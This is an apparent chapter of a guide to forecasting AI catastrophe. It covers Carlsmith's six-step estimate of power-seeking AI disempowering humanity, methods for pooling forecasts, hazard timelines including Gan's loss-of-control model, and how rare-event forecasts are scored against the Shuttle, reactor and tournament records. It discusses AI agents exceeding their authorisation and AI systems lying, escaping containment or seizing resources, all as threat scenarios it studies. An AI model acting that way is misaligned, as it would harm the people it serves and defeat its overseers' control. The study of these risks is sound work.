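The two groups also disagreed about what counts as a good argument. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction. A commenter on the project suggested that the concerned group relied on a long argument because anyone predicting a break with history has to, whereas a sceptic can point to the past. Another commenter agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against its argument.

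## Combining the estimates and stating a timeline

A forecaster who has counted incidents, corrected the count and questioned a panel will have several estimates for the same event, and they will rarely match. She has to combine them into one probability and then distribute it over time. If she has no estimate for the event as a whole, she can start by breaking the event into steps.

### Breaking an event into steps

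*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to combine probability estimates for AI risk, and is now a historical case. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He split the event into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims hold | Product so far |
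|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI systems that plan and understand power become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
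| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the product as about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Being certain of the first claim would have raised the product only to 8%, so he had probably also raised his probabilities for some of the later claims.

Forecasts of this kind can go wrong by treating linked steps as independent. In an invented example, four safeguards must all fail before an agent can do serious damage, and a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time at a careful company and 50% of the time at a careless one, for an average of 30%. Multiplying the four 30% averages together gives a 0.8% chance that all four fail. But all four fail together 6.25% of the time at a careless company and almost never at a careful one, so the true chance is 3.1%, about four times as high.

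Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, as they should be, but he warns that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Someone estimating the fifth claim has to picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and may answer with today's world in mind. To use invented figures, if the third, fourth and fifth probabilities should have been 60%, 80% and 60%, the combined probability would be 14%.

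The number of steps can also affect the answer. People hesitate to give any claim a probability above about 90%, but ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, while ten at 99% multiply to 90%. Carlsmith checked for this by restating his argument as three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in six claims. Using very few steps can also distort the estimate, since someone answering a single broad question may overlook how many things must go wrong.

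The second error is to leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound because it covers only catastrophes in which all six claims are true. Someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out disasters in which people use AI against one another.

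*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reports a shorter formula that multiplies the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse does harm. This formula would leave out nearly every case that matters for the invented $100 million question, because an agent can exceed its authorisation without anyone misusing it.

The 27% estimate from precursors in the invented example omits failures that come without warning, such as a ruinous trade by an agent with a clean record. To include them, a forecaster can multiply the chances that each route does not lead to failure and subtract the result from 1. If failures without warning have a 5% chance, also an invented figure, and are independent of the rest, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.73 × 0.95, or about 31%.

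Breaking an event into steps shows where two people disagree, but it doesn't make the combined estimate precise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his six claims, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Three ways to average

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The mean is 7.0% and the median is 1%. A third method averages the odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The forecaster multiplies the odds together, takes the root, and converts the result back:

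pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

The three odds are about 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.25. The cube root of their product is 0.0136, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.3%. Taking this geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to averaging their logarithms, or log-odds.

The table shows what happens to each method when one forecaster gives a more extreme answer.

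| Method | 0.1%, 1%, 20% | Lowest falls to 1 in a million | Highest rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 7.0% | 17% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 0.14% | 2.1% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the highest answer. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both high and low answers, and one person can make it arbitrarily low by giving a probability close enough to zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which helps if those answers are mostly mistakes but discards information if the people who gave them know something.

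The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean, mainly by arguing that it is correct if one source is right, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which is which. This description fits the earlier example of a forecaster who thought a 1% and a 19% chance of failure equally likely to be the true one. The right forecast was the mean, 10%, but averaging the log-odds would give 4.6%.

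The post also shows that averaging log-odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In its example, three experts forecast three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log-odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.4%. A forecaster can rescale the probabilities to total 100%, but then her probability for one outcome depends on whether she also asked about the others.

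A reply to the post gives a counter-example in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another reply notes that the tenth person may be the only one who looked up the answer, in which case the other nine should carry little weight. A forecaster can't tell from the numbers alone which situation applies.

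Sometimes the right combined estimate lies outside the range of the experts' estimates, so no average can produce it. Suppose two experts both start from a probability of 10%, and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 25%. Each expert's evidence triples the odds, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3. Together, the evidence multiplies the odds by nine, which makes them even, so the combined probability should be 50%.

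Evidence from past forecasts favours averaging log-odds (equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds) for ordinary questions. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with recent forecasts given more weight, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. Without that weighting, the gaps were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138, so favouring recent forecasts reduced the gap more than the choice of average did. The geometric mean of odds also beat the other two on 69 geopolitical questions answered by 1,300 forecasters.

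Probably few of those questions resembled a disaster on which forecasters differ by a factor of 200, which is where the choice of method matters most. Samotsvety's six forecasts of AI causing a million deaths in a year were 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. The group took the geometric mean of the odds and got 9.7%. The median would have been 13% and the arithmetic mean of the probabilities 17%. Publishing the individual forecasts, as Samotsvety did, lets readers apply whichever method they prefer.

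### The combined forecast in the running example

The invented question now has three estimates, all built on invented inputs. A record of three years without a serious failure gave 35%. Precursors, corrected for under-reporting, gave 27%, assuming a failure this large would become public. A panel gave 10%. All three are imperfect, and the forecaster has no reason to rely on only one, so she averages their log-odds.

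| Estimate | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 35% | −0.62 |
| Corrected precursors | 27% | −0.99 |
| Invented panel | 10% | −2.20 |
| Average | 22% | −1.27 |

The mean would be 24% and the median 27%, so the method makes little difference here, much less than the inputs do. The next table changes one input at a time, using the ranges from earlier sections and an invented range for the panel.

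| Change | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Count gives 6%, using a prior based on software failures and frauds | 12% |
| Count gives 57%, using a prior that treats all rates as equally likely | 28% |
| Precursors give 18%, because 80% of them become known | 19% |
| Precursors give 55%, because only 20% become known | 29% |
| Panel gives 2% | 14% |
| Panel gives 30% | 31% |
| All three at their lowest | 6% |
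| All three at their highest | 47% |

The 35% is especially doubtful because it comes from a conventional statistical default. A forecaster who prefers a prior based on real losses should probably report a figure closer to 12%. We keep 22% so that the later calculations all use the same figure.

She must also ask how the panel reached its 10%. If its members had already seen the incident record and the precursor estimate, and lowered them to account for safeguards, averaging all three would count the same evidence twice. In that case the panel's 10% alone might be the best forecast. Giving the panel half the weight and splitting the rest between the other two estimates gives 18%. It would be cleaner to collect the panel's answers before showing it any counts, or to ask each member what they relied on. The first two estimates also overlap, because both depend on what people noticed over the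 same few years.

### From one probability to a set of dates

A 22% chance by the end of 2030 says nothing about whether the danger comes early or late. To assign dates, a forecaster adds up the hazard over the period. The total is the cumulative hazard, H, and

P(failure by then) = 1 − e^(−H)

A 22% probability over four years corresponds to a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.248. If the hazard is constant, each year contributes 0.062, and the chance of a failure by the end of 2027 is 6%. If the hazard doubles every year, the four years contribute in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. The first year's share is then 0.0166, and the chance of a failure by the end of 2027 falls to 1.6%.

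The forecaster could also set each year's hazard using a forecast of how much people will use agents. Suppose agents do 10 billion hours of work in 2027, 25 billion in 2028, 40 billion in 2029 and 50 billion a year from then on (invented figures), with the same risk per hour throughout. The forecaster then divides the total hazard of 0.248 among the years in proportion to the hours.

| By the end of | Constant hazard | Hazard follows forecast use | Hazard doubles yearly |
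|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 2% | 1.6% |
| 2028 | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| 2029 | 17% | 14% | 11% |
| 2030 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 2032 | 31% | 36% | 65% |
| 2035 | 43% | 53% | Nearly 100% |

All three columns give the same figure for 2030, so a single-number answer to the invented question can't distinguish between them. Their figures for 2035 differ sharply. The last column should not be taken literally that far out, because a hazard that doubles every year would be 256 times as high in 2035 as in 2027, and companies and governments would presumably respond to the failures long before then. If the hazard instead stayed at its 2030 level after that year, the last column's figure for 2035 would be 60%.

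The use forecast assumes that an hour of agent work is equally risky every year. If use doubled and better safeguards halved the risk per hour each year, the hazard would stay constant. A forecaster therefore needs to predict the amount of use and the risk per hour separately.

### Models that use capability forecasts

Hazard may depend on what AI systems can do as well as on how many people use them. A simple way to include this is to change the hazard at a capability milestone and estimate when that milestone will be reached. In an invented example, the hazard is 0.02 a year before agents can run a company's software without help and 0.2 a year afterwards. There is a 40% chance that agents reach this milestone at the start of 2029 and a 60% chance that they don't reach it before 2031. The chance of a failure in 2027 to 2030 is 36% in the first scenario and 8% in the second. Only one scenario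 will happen, so the overall chance is the average of these two figures weighted by the probability of each scenario, which is 19%.

A forecast built like this has to change whenever the capability forecast does. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reported that about three months after it published its model, one member had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to an earlier date. Anyone who had tied a jump in hazard to that milestone would have had to move the jump earlier too.

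Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, goes further and makes the hazard change continuously with capability. The model covers an 18-month period that begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. At each moment the hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress] × e^(−S)

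F is capability, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term, h(F), is the danger of using AI at that level, which builds up every month. The second is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the accumulated knowledge from safety research, which reduces both dangers.

In the model, AI speeds up AI research, so the upper half of the capability scale takes only the last three months. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start of the period to 1.20 at the end. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. At 1.20 a month, the chance of catastrophe within one month is 70%.) Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

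The total probability of catastrophe over the 18 months is 75%. By month 15, it would be 69% under a constant hazard with the same total, but it is about 29% under Gan's rising hazard. A government would therefore learn very little from a quiet first year about the risk near the end of the period.

But the 75% is an input to Gan's model. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as does the judgement that a system of outside safety reviews would cut the risk to 40%. Gan then chose the productivity of safety research to match the 40%, so the model can't be evidence for either number. Gan says the figures are not estimates and reruns the scenario with totals of 25%, 10% and 5%. With a total of 10% and the same shape, the chance of catastrophe after 15 months is less than 3%.

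A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), has a table that labels each number as a borrowed judgement, an assumption, a value fitted to match a target, or a result. These labels are worth copying because readers who reject the 75% can replace it and keep the shape, and those who doubt that AI will speed up research so much can see which assumption to change.

Other researchers estimate the steps between a capability and the harm it leads to. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often a chain of events begins by the probability that it runs to the end and the harm if it does. For cyberattacks, the researchers estimate the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these figures for attackers with little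 or no help from AI, then ask experts how the figures would change if attackers had a model with a given score on a test of hacking ability.

In an earlier study of this kind, researchers showed experts progressively harder tasks that a model could solve, and asked how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a particular step. Forecasters can use such estimates to turn a forecast of test scores into a forecast of risk. For the invented question, experts might say that 1 in 1,000 precursors would escalate with agents that score 40% on some test, and 1 in 250 with agents that score 80%. If forecasters expect agents to reach the first score in 2027 and the second in 2030, the hazard quadruples between those years even if use doesn't grow.

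Murray and colleagues ask for a range as well as a best guess for each quantity. They then run Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and recalculates the result. Using ranges can change the forecast as well as its margin of error. Suppose the forecaster with 40 precursors a year thinks the escalation rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,500. The corresponding chances of a serious failure in four years are 80%, 27% and 6%. Their mean is 38%, which is higher than the 27% from the middle rate alone.

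The result is a statement such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage in a year". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the same target, the probability that harm passes a set threshold within a set time, and the invented question also takes this form. The companion work, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each step can depend on earlier steps. This helps avoid the error of treating linked steps as independent.

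Murray and colleagues have tested their method extensively only on cyberattacks. They intend it to cover loss of control too, but concede that there is little data on actual harm from AI to check any such model against. A model for the invented question would also need a different starting point, because there may be no attacker, such as the number of agent sessions and the share in which an agent exceeds its permissions.

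### When the event may never happen

AI forecasters often give a single median date, the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. This can badly mislead readers when the event may never happen.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050. People can easily leave out that assumption when they repeat the date. Multiplying the probabilities that depend on it by 80% gives approximate overall probabilities.

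| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The date by which the event is as likely as not is therefore somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

The gap is larger for rare failures. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and expects it around 2029 if it does, she could report a conditional median of 2029. A reader would probably take that to mean a 50% chance by 2029, when she means 15%. She has no overall median, because she thinks the disaster will probably never happen.

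The shape of the hazard can have the same effect. Suppose three forecasters all put the chance of a failure by the end of 2030 at 22%, as in the running example. The first assumes a constant hazard, under which every possible failure eventually becomes almost certain, and gets a median of early 2038. The second assumes the hazard doubles each year and gets a median of mid-2032. The third assumes the hazard halves each year as companies learn to control their agents. The chance that a failure ever happens is then only 23%, so the third forecast has no median.

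### Stating the result

A useful forecast gives the probability by each date, the range that defensible inputs produce, the conditions it depends on, how much of it rests on counts, and what would change it. The running example's forecast, with every input invented, might read:

A forecast made on 1 January 2027 puts the probability that an AI agent acting outside its authorisation will cause at least $100 million in damage or ten deaths at 2% by the end of 2027, 7% by 2028, 14% by 2029 and 22% by 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from 6% to 47% if all three inputs are at their lowest or highest defensible values. The forecast assumes that agents do five times as much work in 2030 as in 2027, that the risk per hour stays the same, and that a failure this large becomes public. Two thirds of the weight is on two estimates that begin with counts, and one third is on a panel. Both count-based estimates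 also needed judgement, about the prior in one case and about escalation and reporting in the other. Evidence that 1 in 100 precursors escalate, instead of 1 in 500, would raise the 2030 figure to 38%. Two years without a serious failure would lower the chance for the remaining two years to 16% or less.

The range shows how much the estimate changes when reasonable people choose different inputs, and is not a 95% interval. Someone who has to act on a single figure should still use 22%.

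How much a forecaster should be reassured by years without a serious failure depends on her timeline. If 2027 and 2028 pass without one, the chance of a serious failure in 2029 and 2030 is 12% with a constant hazard and 18% with a doubling hazard. These figures assume she hasn't yet revised her view of the hazard itself. By publishing her yearly figures in advance, she commits herself to how much the quiet years should reassure her.

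A vague warning can be rewritten in the same form. Carlsmith ends his report by warning of a "disturbingly substantive risk" that people alive today or their children will see AI systems permanently disempower humanity. One reader might take that phrase to mean 1% and another 50%. His own report supplies most of what a clearer version needs:

In April 2021, Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, or about 8% if AI systems of the relevant kind become possible and affordable by then. Using low and high values for the six claims gave a range of about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. These estimates rest on argument and personal judgement, with no counts of past events. Early systems that lie to people, escape from contained environments or take resources without permission would be a reason for more worry, while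 learning that one of the six claims is false would be a reason for much less.

The rewritten warning still gives no probability for any date before 2070. A reader in 2040 who has seen no catastrophe can't tell from Carlsmith's forecast whether to feel reassured or whether he expected most of the danger to come later.

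## Checking forecasts of events that seldom happen

Once a forecaster has published a probability for each date, anyone can compare her forecast with what happens. This works badly for rare disasters, because forecasters who gave probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10% all thought the most likely outcome was no disaster.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a penalty, so lower scores are better. The Brier score is the squared gap between the two:

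(f − x)²

The Brier score of a forecast is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. Both rules are proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

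The average Brier score over many questions is the sum of two parts. One measures poor calibration, and the other, called refinement, measures how badly the forecaster separates events from non-events. The table applies this split to the three invented forecasters, who answered the same 100 questions. A was well calibrated and sorted the questions well, B gave every question 30%, and C sorted the questions as well as A but always gave too high a probability.

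| | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Forecaster B | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Forecaster C | 0.077 | 0.140 | 0.217 |

B and C have nearly the same total for different reasons. C could improve by lowering all her probabilities, while B would have to learn something about the questions.

For rare events, the choice of rule matters more. The next table compares forecasts of 1% and 0.1%.

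| | Brier score, 1% | Brier score, 0.1% | Log score, 1% | Log score, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Event | 0.980 | 0.998 | 4.61 | 6.91 |

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 1%. If the event happens, the first forecaster does only 2% worse than the second on the Brier score, but 50% worse on the log score. If the true chance is 1%, her average over a very large number of such questions would be 0.8% worse on the Brier score and 25% worse on the log score. A tenfold error in a small probability can therefore have almost no effect on a Brier score.

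The log score's own drawback is that one event can outweigh all the others. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Until an event happens, the person who said 0.1% is ahead under both rules, and someone who said zero is further ahead. An organisation that promoted forecasters based on annual rankings would therefore favour those who dismissed rare disasters until one happened.

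### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on their rate is 3/300, or 1%. So it takes about 300 questions without an event to show that her 1% was not too low. The same record can't show whether it was too high, because a rate of 1 in 10,000 would very likely also have produced none.

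It takes fewer questions to show that a forecaster is much too confident than to show that she is right. If she correctly gives each of 300 events a 0.1% chance, there is only a 4% chance that two or more will happen. If the true rate is 1%, that chance is 80%. So 300 questions would probably be enough to refute her forecast if it were ten times too low, but she would need about 3,000 without an event to establish that the rate is no higher than 0.1%.

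Finding 300 independent questions about AI failures is difficult. An organiser could ask, for each of 300 companies, whether an agent will cause a serious loss there, but many of those companies would use the same few models. In the extreme case, all 300 use one model, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that causes a loss at every company. A year without losses would then provide about as much evidence as one question.

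### Why waiting settles little

Suppose a worried group puts the chance of a disaster in the next ten years at 20%, and a sceptical group puts it at 0.4%. If both assume a constant hazard, the worried group gives a 97.8% chance of no disaster in the first year, and the sceptics give 99.96%. A year without a disaster therefore multiplies the odds that the sceptics are right, rather than the worried group, by 0.9996 ÷ 0.978, or 1.02. A full decade without one multiplies the original odds by 0.996 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25.

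An observer who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would put the probability that the sceptics are right at 50.5% after one year without a disaster and 55% after ten. The evidence would take about 137 such years to favour the sceptics by 20 to 1. A disaster within the decade would multiply the odds that the worried group is right by 50.

These figures apply only if the worried group expects the same risk every year. If it expected the risk to double annually, with the same 20% total, it would put the first-year risk at only about 0.02%, below the sceptics' 0.04%. A quiet first year would then count very slightly in the worried group's favour.

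### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew often enough to test very different estimates of the same risk. After Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranging from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

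Two of the space shuttle's 135 missions ended in disaster, Challenger's in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003, a frequency of about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been 39% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Two losses were therefore enough to refute the managers' estimate, but not to measure the risk precisely, since the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 5%. Feynman reported both estimates after the first loss, so hindsight may have raised the engineers' estimate, though the managers evidently kept theirs.

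The average over 135 flights also hides changes in the risk. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA study, describes a way to calculate the risk at earlier milestones using the agency's risk model, updated with what it had learned in 30 years of flights. A NASA analysis of this kind, reported by the space history site collectSPACE, put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. If those figures are right, even the engineers were far too optimistic about the early flights. At those rates, NASA should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in the first 25 flights, and it lost one. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the early risks are model estimates that nobody can confirm by counting losses.

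New rockets generally fail more often at first than their designers calculate. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, attribute this to risk models that describe a mature vehicle whose early faults have largely been removed through testing and use. They instead estimate the risk of a first flight from the early records of other rockets.

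### Nuclear reactors

People disagree about which nuclear reactor accidents should count when checking forecasts. Analysts calculate a reactor's core-damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that seriously damage the fuel, by combining the failure rates of components such as pumps and power supplies with those of operators. For large reactors built in the twentieth century, the calculated rates are typically between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At those rates, we would expect between 0.2 and 2 such accidents in the roughly 20,000 reactor-years that the world's commercial reactors have operated.

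| Accidents included | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three damaged reactors counted separately | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus earlier partial meltdowns at Fermi 1, Lucens and Saint-Laurent (two) | 9 | 1 in 2,200 |

The chance of at least three accidents would be about one in three if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, and about one in a thousand if it were 1 in 100,000. So even the shortest list is hard to reconcile with the lowest calculated rates, though not with the highest.

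People who defend the lower rates have reasons to shorten the list further. Chernobyl's design was very different from that of most Western reactors. Fukushima's meltdowns began with an earthquake and tsunami, while many calculations cover only faults that start inside the plant. Some of the earlier meltdowns happened in experimental reactors, which should be counted only if the total operating years include theirs. Operators also made changes after each major accident, so the old rate may be too high for today's plants.

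Each of these arguments is reasonable, but an analyst who chooses exclusions after the accidents can make almost any calculated rate look right. The argument for excluding Fukushima is the weakest, because people who live near a reactor need to know the risk from every cause. After a disaster, AI developers could make similar exclusions by blaming a badly configured test or an obsolete model. The rules of the invented question therefore state in advance that tests count.

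### The tournament's first results

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 172 questions, and 38 of them had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also notes.

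Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
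| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four questions were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and the results would favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of about 65. But the questions are closely related. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong on all four, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an earlier case, an exercise from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH and similar tests.

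The forecasters underestimated some technologies and overestimated others. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, and these formulas are hard to beat on such questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but none that it beat the trend formula.

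The institute had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. A reader therefore can't use the results to choose between the experts' higher estimate of extinction from AI and the superforecasters' lower one. The results also don't show that short-run and long-run forecasting skill are unrelated, because with only 38 questions, some of the differences in measured accuracy were luck, which would hide a modest relationship.

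Superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than experts did. This would imply that they also underestimated the danger only if their low estimates of risk depended on slow progress. Someone could have expected AI to win a gold medal in 2025 and still thought that people would keep control of it. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

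### Forecasts over 25 years

The longest test of this kind began in 1988. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts that 13 people made that year and 34 people made in 1997. The participants estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that various borders would change or regions would secede. The last forecasts could be checked in 2022.

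| Average Brier score | Experts in the subject | Others |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts beat the other participants. Over 10 and 25 years they also clearly beat a formula that used the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not just raising more alarms. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), adds that the experts did better whatever probability a reader treated as the threshold for alarm. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, and accuracy declined with longer forecast periods 2.5 times as fast as it did on nuclear weapons.

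Some forecasts over 25 years can be accurate, and knowledge of a subject sometimes helps. But the researchers chose slow-moving subjects where forecasters had a fair chance, and they acknowledge that the samples were small and the period was calm. The events were also not very rare, since about 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change within 25 years. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero, which the researchers had to replace with 1% to calculate the log score. The study therefore gives no evidence about whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

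Participants in 1997 also estimated the chance of nuclear war in the next ten years. The experts gave an average of 5% and the others gave 13%. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated how both groups would have scored if a war had happened.

| History | Brier score, experts | Brier score, others | Log score, experts | Log score, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war (what happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
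| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

If one war had broken out, the ranking would have reversed, even though the forecasts would have been the same. The researchers recommend log scores for such questions because they penalize forecasters more heavily for giving a very low probability to a catastrophe that then happens. This changes the forecasters' incentives, but it can't show who was right about a war that didn't happen.

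### Taleb's objection

All these scores treat an event as something that either happens or doesn't. Nassim Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that skill at such forecasts is weak evidence of how well someone can handle real losses, which vary in size. He gives the example of a trader who thinks the market will probably go up but bets that it will fall. This is consistent, because a fall is less likely but could be very large.

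The difference is greatest when losses are fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total. In the standard model, the chance of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and a smaller α means a fatter tail. The expected loss from events above a threshold K is

K × P(loss > K) + ∫ P(loss > x) dx, with x running from K upwards

A yes-or-no forecast gives only P(loss > K). The second term depends on how far losses exceed K. In this model, the average size of a loss above K is K × α ÷ (α − 1) when α is greater than 1. The table applies this to a 22% chance of a loss above $100 million, ignoring deaths and the possibility of multiple such losses. The values of α are invented, except for 1.15, which Taleb uses in an illustration.

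| α | Average loss once it exceeds $100 million | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $150 million | $33 million |
| 1.5 | $300 million | $66 million |
| 1.15 | $767 million | $169 million |
| 1 or less | No finite average | No finite value |

Forecasters who agree on 22% could thus disagree about the expected loss by a factor of five or more. Real losses have a ceiling, so the infinite values in the last row mean only that the expected loss depends mostly on how bad the worst case could be. That can't be learned from a record of whether each event happened.

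In 2020, Taleb and two colleagues applied the argument to pandemics and said that single-number forecasts of fat-tailed quantities violate probability theory. They called tournament forecasting a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that tournaments were never meant to measure extreme losses. The intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would be settled soon, and the organisers chose events that they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare events must be before the methods stop helping.

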